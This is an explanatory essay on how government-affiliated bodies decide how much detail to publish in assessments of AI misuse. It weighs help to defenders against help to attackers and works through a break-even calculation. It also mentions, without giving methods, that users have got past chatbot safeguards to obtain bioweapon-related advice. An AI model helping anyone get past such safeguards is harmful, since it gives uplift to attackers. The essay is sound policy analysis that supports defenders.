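# Publishing government-affiliated assessments of AI misuse: what to disclose, what to withhold and whose view it is

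## Who publishes assessments of AI misuse, and why publication is difficult

Governments publish assessments of how people could misuse artificial intelligence (AI) to commit fraud, break into computer networks, spread propaganda, plan violence or build weapons. So do organisations that governments fund, commission or belong to. The publishers range from security agencies with access to classified intelligence to panels of university professors. They write mainly for people who can reduce the danger, many of whom have no security clearance and would otherwise hear of it late. Publication is difficult because criminals can also read the assessments, and readers who see a government's name on the cover may assume that every sentence states that government's position.

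### The basic terms

A *threat assessment* is a reasoned judgement of who could cause what harm, by what means and how likely it is. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency, published one in 2026. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals, but highly likely to help them operate faster, more efficiently and at greater scale.

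Something is *dual-use* if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Surveillance tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues noted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Knowledge can also be dual-use. An account of how fraudsters clone voices is useful to both a bank's security staff and a beginner in fraud.

*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without the information or tool. The comparison matters because much dangerous material is already available in libraries and on the web. In the tests behind *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, AI platforms provided uplift by saving time. They produced no new information, but assembled existing information into viable attack plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

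An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A publisher that releases working instructions for misuse cannot fix the problem with a correction, as it could with a false claim. Often only part of a finding is hazardous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a company or country that discovers that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. Telling others about the risk may benefit everyone, but the methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities from the system could be sensitive to share.

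*Defenders* are those who can reduce the risk. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, includes AI developers, government agencies, policymakers and other private companies in this group. For example, a bank that tightens its telephone checks after reading a warning about voice cloning is a defender.

### The publishers, by closeness to government

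A *government-affiliated body* is a public agency, or a contractor, advisory board, institute or international organisation that a government funds, commissions or belongs to. How far a government is committed to the text of an assessment varies widely among these bodies.

Some agencies publish assessments in their own name. In the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, the assessment team describes itself as "the authoritative voice on the cyber threat to the UK". The team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. Outsiders cannot check the classified intelligence, so for some claims they have to rely on the agency's reputation instead of cited sources.

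An official discussion paper is also a government's own work, but it is meant to start a debate. The best-known example is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from 2023, the year the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent" and leaves out military uses. By its own account, it draws on intelligence assessments as well as research, expert insights and open sources. It also uses a scale called a probability yardstick, on which "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, and "remote chance" 5% or less.

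The judgements in Annex B are firm and general. The writers thought that, up to 2025, generative AI (systems that create text, images and other content) was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. It would almost certainly let less sophisticated people attempt attacks that had been beyond them, but was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking. They wrote that generative AI can assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones, but that attackers would still have difficulty getting components and equipment and gaining the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. They mentioned several classes of technique for attacking AI systems and described each in a phrase. A minister or a hospital manager could act on most of this, while an attacker would learn very little from it. The writers also thought that disproportionate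 public anxiety could keep people from adopting a useful technology.

A contractor writes for a department that pays for the work but does not necessarily agree with it. For example, the US firm Gladstone AI wrote *Defense in Depth* (2024) for the State Department.

Advisory boards are further removed from government. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel in 2025, which first produced the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members serve in their personal capacities and had full discretion over the content. They state that the text does not represent the views of the United Nations, although the UN holds the copyright. No member has to endorse every point in it.

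International organisations publish assessments under their own names but still distance themselves from the views in them. Two UN bodies, UNICRI (crime and justice research) and UNCCT (counter-terrorism), jointly wrote *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), on the use of AI for terrorist purposes. The report carries a disclaimer that its opinions and recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of the United Nations or the government of Saudi Arabia.

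Scientific reports involving several governments are harder to classify. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat, the British Crown owns the text, and ministers from the UK and India wrote forewords. But the independent writing team had full discretion over the content, and the panel gave only technical feedback. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, any individual writer, or the chair, Yoshua Bengio, although he bears ultimate responsibility for it.

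Finally, government staff and invited scholars write under their own names in official journals. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy publishes CTC Sentinel (2026), whose April issue led with an article by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage on AI and the future of political violence. The editors state that the views are those of the authors and not of the academy. The editors of The Next Wave (2025), a technical journal of the US National Security Agency, use a similar disclaimer. A Research Short that the National Intelligence University (NIU) published in 2023 has a blunter one: such papers "are not finished intelligence", and the opinions are solely the author's. These writers may have closer access to secret material than any professor on a UN panel, but their employers take less responsibility for the conclusions.

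### The two questions behind every release

Whoever releases an assessment has to answer two questions. Does the content help defenders more than attackers? And whose view is it?

The case for publishing is strong because so many defenders depend on assessments made by others. The UN panel found that most states, including many rich ones, lack the experts to evaluate the strongest AI models themselves, and Annex B judged it highly likely that governments would not have full insight into private companies' progress. Withholding detail, however, makes it harder for readers to tell a well-founded warning from a weak one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) responds to this problem by proposing a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. The literature suggested that such tests have substantial limitations, which published reports often fail to convey. The standard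 calls for fuller reporting, but it also flags the items most likely to create information hazards and recommends that, for those items, a third party attest to what the public cannot see.

A statement of independence does not settle the second question. When the United Nations announced its panel's report, it described the members as independent of any government, company or institution. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates that independence. The objection has some force, because readers can learn from the members' "personal capacity" whom they do not speak for, but little about who might influence them.

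Whose view an assessment represents and what it should disclose are separate questions, although an official label and a dangerous passage both make a publisher nervous. A disclaimer limits what readers may take a text to say, or on whose behalf. It can move responsibility for a judgement from a ministry to a named scholar, but an attacker would learn the same thing from a paragraph of working instructions whether it appeared under a ministry's crest or under the words "the author's views alone".

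A warning can also gain official authority without becoming more dangerous to publish. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a serious warning, but it contains no method. If thirty governments adopted it as their official position, it would become more authoritative without teaching anyone how to make a weapon.

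However, an author's standing can itself give an attacker information. If people with access to classified reporting confirm that a technique works, that is worth more to an attacker than a rumour. A disclaimer barely reduces this value, since everyone can see where the authors work. An official connection can therefore make the first question harder to answer well, and disowning the text afterwards does not help.

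### Where the norms came from

Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold results on nuclear fission. He failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940, American scientists and journal editors set up a voluntary system in which a committee screened papers on uranium. The US Congress made secrecy a legal requirement with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which data on atomic weapons were secret unless officials released them.

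Secrecy on that model suits a field whose practitioners mostly work for the state. In computer security, by contrast, private companies are usually the ones who can repair a flaw, and somebody has to tell them about it. The field therefore developed *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix a problem before telling the public. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* applies the idea loosely to AI by having whoever discovers a worrying capability report it through a coordinator, so that defenders have as much time as possible before the public learns of it. Biologists, meanwhile, argued over whether journals should print the full methods of experiments that made dangerous pathogens more transmissible, most famously the H5N1 bird flu virus.

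Brundage and colleagues brought these precedents into AI. Their 2018 report had 26 authors, from universities, the AI company OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere, and grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Looking about five years ahead, they expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and therefore available to more people, make new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. They also recommended that the field adopt good practice from areas with more experience, such as computer security, and bring a wider range of people into the discussion.

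What they wrote about openness bears most directly on publication. AI researchers at the time put nearly everything online, sometimes down to the source code, and those who held something back usually did so to avoid losing a later result to a rival. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it might be right to delay some findings, or not publish them at all, for reasons of security. They did not propose a rule. They listed arrangements worth studying:

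- assessing risk before publication in areas of special concern;
- letting customers use a capability through a central provider without seeing its technical details;
- sharing some results only among organisations that meet set criteria, such as good information security.

They also cautioned that nobody should use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that serves commercial interests, and that those who adopt new restrictions should state their reasons publicly. Stating reasons publicly is awkward for a security agency, because those reasons may be classified.

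They had little evidence that restriction works and did not overstate it. They thought that a crackdown by Reddit and other websites on discussion of face-swapping software, around the turn of 2018, had probably slowed the tool's spread at least somewhat, mainly among less sophisticated users.

### No single binding rule

No binding rule covers all these publications. Secrecy laws bind officials who hold classified material, but they do not cover text assembled from public facts, and much of the uplift from AI comes from such text. The reporting standard proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most initiatives for managing AI risk were still voluntary too, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

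The nearest thing to a publication rule is a bill before the US Congress. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to produce a yearly assessment of the threat from terrorist organisations that use generative AI. The Secretary would have to submit each assessment in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, and post the unclassified part on the department's website. That part could not include anything marked "For Official Use Only" or kept from the public under freedom of information law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in November 2025, and LegiScan's *US HB1736*, a tracking page, showed it still waiting in a Senate committee in September 2026. Two senators introduced their own version, the US Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), in June, and it went to the same committee.

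If enacted, the bill would bind one department on one subject. It would also leave the hardest judgement unresolved, because its test for withholding material is whether existing rules already keep it from the public, and material that those rules allow to be published can still help an attacker.

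## Weighing help to defenders against help to attackers

To judge whether a text will prevent more attacks than it assists, a publisher has to compare releasing it with withholding it. A frightening passage may be harmless because fraudsters already know what it describes, while the detail an attacker was missing may be in a passage that seems dull.

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, wrote about two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity, because if anyone can inspect a system, someone will find its faults and repair them. The other slogan, from the Second World War, is that loose lips sink ships. According to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire resolved the conflict by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how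 much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases, shown here with simple examples.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source: program code that many people can inspect and repair | Information sharing: a warning about a new fraud, which banks need and other fraudsters could copy |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain: facts that both sides already have | Military: the position of a minefield |

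Swire's table gives a clear answer for the open source and military cases, but not for information sharing, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot. Assessments of AI misuse usually fall under information sharing. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, is favorable but notes that Swire rates his factors only as high or low, without numbers.

### What attackers gain

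A more detailed account came out of a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics replied, using arguments from computer security, that malicious people would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed such models to study them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show how easily an attacker could do it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for AI research. They listed the factors that determine whether a piece of knowledge is more useful for attack or defence. They had research papers in mind, but most of the list also applies to threat assessments.

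A publication helps only the attackers who read and understand it. A conference paper full of equations reaches few criminals. A government report with a press release and newspaper coverage reaches many more, and the plain English that a hospital manager needs also makes it easier for criminals to follow. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, count professional jargon among the things that can keep biological knowledge from attackers, though they doubt that this protection will last as science becomes more accessible.

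Attackers might also have learned the same thing without the publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. Swire's article helps to explain why it varies so much between targets. He argues that secrecy works well against a first attack, but poorly when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly with little effort and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. A public chatbot is a similar target because anyone with an account can test its safeguards repeatedly, whereas someone who keeps testing a power station's fence risks arrest. Withholding information about a chatbot's weaknesses therefore protects it less than withholding the same information about a power station.

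Shevlane and Dafoe argue for considering wrongdoers as a whole, not only the most capable. An intelligence service with its own researchers may learn little from a public report, but most wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power. Lewis and colleagues offer a practical rule. If a publisher expects a few highly skilled attackers, it can share an easily discovered hazard widely, because they probably know it already. If it expects many unskilled ones, sharing even an easily rediscovered fact can be risky, since many of them would never have found it on their own.

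Finally, attackers have to be able to apply what they read, and one text rarely contains everything they need. Lewis and colleagues compare attackers' projects to a puzzle, in which a piece of information is less hazardous the more other pieces are still missing. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish. It may be a scientific result, but it may also be the practical skill needed to carry out a technique, which scientists seldom write down. Information that can replace a scarce resource, such as money or equipment, is also especially hazardous. Attackers can use defensive knowledge too. For example, they can learn what a cloned voice has to get past from a description of how a bank detects one.

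Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have found it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with the content. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very skilled attackers gain from its publication. If a text comes with a ready-made tool, the zone extends to people with almost no skill. A publisher that knows which group of attackers worries it most can decide what to leave out.

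### What defenders gain

A warning is of little use to defenders who already know about the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe regard a warning as redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, but news of a particular weakness is valuable when there are many hidden ones. Defenders also differ in what they can find out for themselves. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and would often discover a weakness unaided, while a county hospital or a parliamentary committee would not.

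The next question is whether a remedy exists. Software flaws usually have one, and programmers can often write it within weeks. Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher from computer security, where people expect a patch to follow the announcement, published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels. He wrote that no simple countermeasure would fully work short of abandoning master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Many kinds of AI misuse are closer to the master-key weakness than to a software flaw. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch.

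Publishers can also be wrong about whether a remedy exists, and secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. This left few other groups able to work on the problem. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that its sequence was less distinct and that existing antitoxins worked better than originally reported. Lewis and colleagues suggest that wider disclosure might have been safer in this case.

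A remedy must then reach the people who need it, which is quick where one organisation can impose it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, though it cannot do the same for a model that people have downloaded. However, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) warned that no generative AI system was immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous development. Where defenders are scattered, the case for publication is often stronger. Swire concluded that disclosure does most good when there are many users, no way of reaching only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy that can order them to act. An army can use passwords and a chain of command to warn its own side in private, but nobody can privately warn every small firm exposed to voice fraud.

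Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their conclusion applies only partly to threat assessments, because a research paper describes a technique others can use and warns people only as a by-product, whereas a well-edited assessment is mostly warning. But their main reason, that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw, still applies. If the remedy requires millions of people to change whom they trust on the telephone, no report will achieve that in a few weeks.

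### The break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose 2,000 organisations share a weakness, and each has a 5% chance per year of an attack that costs it $1 million. Expected losses are 2,000 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $100 million a year. A government body then publishes an account of the weakness and how to fix it. Organisations that fix it are safe. For the others, the yearly chance of an attack rises to 6% because more attackers now know the method.

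If 30% of the organisations fix the flaw, 1,400 remain exposed and expected losses are 1,400 × 0.06 × $1 million, or $84 million, which is $16 million less than without publication. If only 10% fix it, 1,800 remain exposed and expected losses are $108 million, which is $8 million more than without publication.

To find the point where the gain becomes a loss, let *p* be the original chance of an attack, *d* the increase caused by publication, and *f* the share of organisations that fix the flaw. Publication breaks even when expected losses are the same with it and without it:

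(1 − *f*) × (*p* + *d*) = *p*

The number of organisations and the cost of an attack would appear on both sides, so they cancel out. Solving for *f* gives:

*f* = *d* / (*p* + *d*)

Publication reduces expected losses if more than one in six organisations (0.01 / 0.06) act on it, which here means at least 334 of the 2,000.

The break-even share depends only on the ratio of *d* to *p*. If publication doubled the chance of an attack, half the organisations would have to fix the flaw to break even. If the attack had been almost unknown, with a yearly chance of 0.1%, the same rise of one percentage point would raise the break-even share to 91%. Publicising a novel method is therefore much riskier than publicising a common one, even when the added danger looks equally small. A higher cost per attack does not change the break-even share, but it makes wrongly publishing or wrongly withholding more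 expensive.

The result can reverse if some organisations would have fixed the flaw without publication, perhaps because a supplier told them privately. If a fifth would have done so, expected losses without publication are $80 million instead of $100 million. A publication that raises the share to 30% leaves losses at $84 million, so it now does net harm. The share that must fix the flaw for publication to break even has doubled to one in three.

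Delay has a similar effect. Suppose nobody would have acted without the report, and 30% act on it, but only after six months. During those months, 600 organisations face the higher risk, which adds $18 million. Losses in the first year come to $102 million, slightly more than if the report had not been published. With these numbers, publication reduces first-year losses only if the fix takes less than about five months. Over several years, it still reduces losses substantially, provided the attackers do not move on to something else.

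*d* is the hardest number to estimate. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software flaws, offers some evidence. Full disclosure of a flaw left the total volume of attacks unchanged, but the attacks came earlier. That would make *d* positive at first, when the fewest organisations have applied the fix, and close to zero in the long run. The effect was greater when many other flaws were becoming known, perhaps because attackers choose periods when security staff are overstretched. It is uncertain whether fraud or propaganda follows the same pattern, since neither can be fixed with a patch.

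The calculation also counts only attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and civilian control, and said that their framework should be only one input to a decision. The omission matters a good deal for a government body, because a legislature that never learns of a threat cannot ask why the responsible agency did so little about it. A publisher might reasonably accept a small loss of security so that the legislature can ask.

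### Where the calculation breaks down

Attacks on 2,000 organisations happen often enough to count, but nobody has such counts for engineered epidemics. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophes involving AI. Specialists disagree about how the scenarios would unfold and which figures to put into them. The methods engineers use for nuclear reactors depend on listing in advance the ways a system might fail, which engineers cannot do for a general-purpose AI system.

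Suppose a publication adds one in a million to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If it adds one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year. With no record of such events, an expert could defend either probability, and the decision to publish would depend on which one the expert chose.

Lewis and colleagues advise caution in this situation, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. The advice is sound when publication would bring modest benefits, but it is less helpful when the text is itself a warning of the catastrophe, since silence could then have terrible consequences too. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and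 some readers feared that somebody would modify smallpox in the same way. Others thought the paper had helped security by showing that vaccines alone would not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues argue that "raising the alarm" has to be a stronger reason than usual when the worst case threatens civilisation, though they do not say that the paper should have stayed secret.

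Biology also undermines the assumption that a fix is available and will spread within the year. There was still no HIV vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, decades after the epidemic began. When a remedy takes that long, *f* stays near zero for years while *d* takes effect at once. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that advanced AI can help experts identify threats earlier and develop new countermeasures. OpenAI sells such systems, so it has an interest in the claim. If the claim is right, some remedies will arrive sooner, but somebody would still have to manufacture them and get them to patients.

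Withholding biological findings can also harm people. In the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu experiments, opponents of publication feared that the altered sequences would make an attacker's work much easier. Supporters wanted those who monitor wild bird flu to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature among the "bad actors", because withholding findings to hinder an attacker can also make a natural epidemic harder to prevent.

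Publication can reduce total losses while leaving some organisations worse off. In the case where it saved $16 million, the 600 organisations that fixed the flaw each cut their expected losses by $50,000, or $30 million together. Expected losses rose by $10,000 for each of the other 1,400, or $14 million together. These may well be the smaller organisations, with no security staff to read government reports. The total may also leave out the people harmed, because fraudsters may turn to pensioners once banks have tightened their checks. A publisher cannot use the total to decide whether the gain to one group justifies the loss to another. It can use the figures to decide where to spend effort, because each slow organisation that it persuades to act saves $60,000 a year in expected losses.

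### "The information is already public"

People who publish something alarming often defend it by saying that anyone could have looked it up. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, made this argument after studying whether chatbots helped people to plan biological attacks. The researchers found that the troubling outputs "generally mirror information readily available on the internet" and inferred that the models did not substantially increase the risk. They added that they had not measured how far the models were from the knowledge such an attack requires. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic similarly said in April 2026 that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. By then the models were far more capable than those RAND had tested, so RAND's finding could no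 longer support the companies' claim.

The argument is right that if attackers already have the facts, *d* is small and publication does little damage. But "public" covers both a newspaper headline and a table in an unread engineering thesis. An attacker who wants to use the thesis has to know that it exists, find it among thousands of others, judge whether it is correct and combine it with other material. A better test, from Lewis and colleagues, is whether the text adds significantly to what is already *widely* available.

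A 2008 US government report obtained by Secrecy News noted several incidents in which terrorists or irregular forces had reportedly used Google Earth to plan or carry out attacks. The service put so many satellite photographs in one easily searched place that governments and others got a number of sites excluded from detailed coverage, even though it had disclosed no military secrets.

AI models and expert reports both add value by selecting and combining known facts, as the platforms did in the GAO's tests. Novelty is therefore a poor test of hazard, because a text could take every sentence from a public source and still amount to a plan of attack.

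*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways that information can enable harm. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs; sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible. An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points out an especially potent idea or fact, even one that is already known. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points out the promising ones shortens that search. The claim that information is already public therefore answers concerns about data hazards, and often about idea hazards, but not about attention hazards.

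A publisher who argues that attackers learn nothing from a report because everything in it is public should also explain what defenders learn from it. A professional fraudster studies fraud all week, while a hospital manager has an hour for it, so a digest may teach the manager things the fraudster already knows. But the publisher has to show this, rather than assume that selecting and explaining public material helps only defenders.

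A related argument is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard this, along with the claim that a text adds only a little to what is already in print, because if everyone reasoned this way, everyone would publish. They want each author to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". The rule makes sense for predictions about other people's behaviour, which are easy to make and hard to check. It goes too far if it requires a publisher to ignore what attackers demonstrably know today, because an agency that withholds a method already circulating on criminal forums gains no security and leaves its readers less prepared.

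The strongest reply from those who favour publication is that if a capable model can gather and combine scattered facts in a few hours, attackers do not need a government report to do it for them. Publication then adds less harm, and will add even less as models improve. This argument is serious but has limits. Safeguards still block some requests, although SFist reports that users have got past them. A model's plan may also contain errors that a beginner cannot see, whereas an official report comes with an assurance that experts have checked it.

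Models also change who can use a report. Someone who could not have followed a technical annex in 2020 can now ask a chatbot to explain it. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone therefore shifts toward less skilled attackers. Moderately skilled attackers leave it because a model can help them find the method without the report, and less skilled ones enter it because a model can help them understand the report. Which effect is larger probably depends on the crime. Fraud takes little beyond a good plan, but experts told reporters in April 2026 that a biological attack would still take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

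Defenders can use the same models as attackers to combine information themselves, so a report becomes somewhat less useful to both as a digest. It keeps its official authority, which also helps a security manager who needs to persuade a finance director.

### When a warning attracts attackers

Some publications do harm without disclosing any method. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they considered such weapons useful, then developed its own and used them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

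Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since histories of weapons programmes record the warnings that somebody acted on, and nobody has listed those that terrorists ignored. But the cases do show that a warning without technical detail can lead a state or a well-funded group to act, so removing that detail does not make a text entirely safe.

A new warning is less likely to give attackers ideas if people already discuss the subject widely. Another report on voice-cloning fraud will give hardly anyone the idea, but a ranking of a country's least protected targets might, even if engineers already know every entry. Bostrom points out that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. He also thinks that a vivid description can stir up states of mind that dry prose doesn't, which is an argument for the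 dry style usual in government reports.

Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that officials are hiding something may conclude that it is worth finding. Lewis and colleagues add that a public row over whether a finding should have been published advertises the finding, reveals to attackers which approaches the experts fear, and rewards people who want to be notorious.

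The people who decide what to publish are not neutral either. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets is the chief source of power for many insiders, so they readily see publication as a danger. Scholars have the opposite bias and tend to think their own field should be promoted, so Bostrom considers bringing in less prejudiced outsiders. He thinks it is often best to ignore a hazard because the benefits of information are so much greater, and that when the danger comes from a partial account, publishing more may reduce it. If a hazard is serious enough to justify restriction, Lewis and colleagues would like people to decide early, preferably before the research begins, when there is no finding yet to hide or fight over.

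## Choosing how much detail to publish

A publisher can usually release part of an assessment and withhold the rest. If testers find that a chatbot helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, they can give a general warning, report the size of the effect, name the chatbot, describe the test or publish the conversations. The table lists these options from least to most specific.

| What the publisher releases | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
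|---|---|---|
| A bare warning | A reason to act, and support for spending money | Confirmation that experts are worried |
| A judgement with a stated probability | A way to rank this threat against others | A hint about which attacks experts expect to work |
| Aggregated results | Evidence of how large the problem is and how fast it is growing | Evidence that AI is worth trying |
| Results for named models | Knowledge of which product to fix, avoid or watch | Knowledge of which product to use |
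| Methods | A way to repeat the test or find its flaws | Part of a working procedure, if the test imitates an attack |
| Test items | A way to judge whether the test measures a real danger | A list of the steps that experts consider decisive |
| Raw outputs | A way to check the scoring | The model's answers, including any that work |

More specific information is not always more dangerous. Publishing the marking scheme for a chemistry quiz is harmless, but naming the one chatbot whose safeguards fail in ten minutes is dangerous. Publishers can also decide how much detail to give for each finding in a document, and most do.

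### Warnings and probabilities

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a warning on 22 June 2026 that gave no evidence or probabilities. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the leaders of six agencies wrote that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence in computer security, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They urged executives to take five practical steps, such as installing security updates faster and dealing with unsupported systems, and acknowledged that none was new.

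Attackers learned almost nothing from the agencies' June warning, and security managers did not learn much either, but its six signatures may persuade a board to pay for work that staff have wanted for years. The warning's weakness is that nobody can say what would prove it wrong. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) took "months" to refer to the arrival of attacks, although the agencies had also written that adversaries were already using AI. In November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials saw the surge in software flaws found by vendors as evidence of the transformation, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. The June wording is vague enough to be consistent with both the surge in flaws and the lack of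 an observed rise in attacks.

The NCSC commits itself to more by using the probability yardstick, which also appears in Annex B, for every judgement or prediction. On this scale, "likely" means 55 to 75% and "almost certain" means 95% or more. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of computer intrusion more effective and efficient. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, assuming that defences lagged or did not change.

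A hospital manager can use these judgements to set priorities. The assessors wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further, which gives the manager a reason to install updates this week instead of next month. Publishing this gives professional criminals little help, because they already knew that outdated systems are easy targets.

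Stated probabilities are especially useful when the evidence is secret, because readers can still check how often the predictions come true. When the British minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment, he said "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The government released the judgements without the intelligence reports behind them. Readers also cannot inspect the classified sources that the NCSC used, alongside open ones, for its assessment to 2028. If the assessors are well calibrated, eight or nine out of ten events they call "highly likely" should happen by the stated date.

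One of the 2025 judgements can already be compared with later evidence. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, announced that GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. A simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one, so this result does not refute the NCSC's judgement of "unlikely". But outsiders can make the comparison because the NCSC was specific about the kind of attack and the date.

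Public announcements and news reports can easily omit an assessment's probabilities. According to Martin, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack (one that locks up the victim's data for money) on British critical infrastructure by 2028. On the scale, "highly likely" leaves a 10 to 20% chance that this will not happen. But the headline of *Cyber chief*, a notice on the NCSC's own website, described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will", though its summary line kept "likely".

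The difference matters because the agency is surer of some predictions than others. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* records a June 2026 judgement that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. If both predictions appear without their probability terms, readers cannot tell that the NCSC was more confident of one. An agency that chooses a probability term should put it in the headline.

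### Results, with and without names

AISI published pooled test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems. Most of the report's charts show the best performance so far by any company's model. AISI found, for example, that the best models completed half of the apprentice-level computer security tasks, compared with less than 9% in late 2023. AISI said it aimed to illustrate trends, not to compare particular models or developers.

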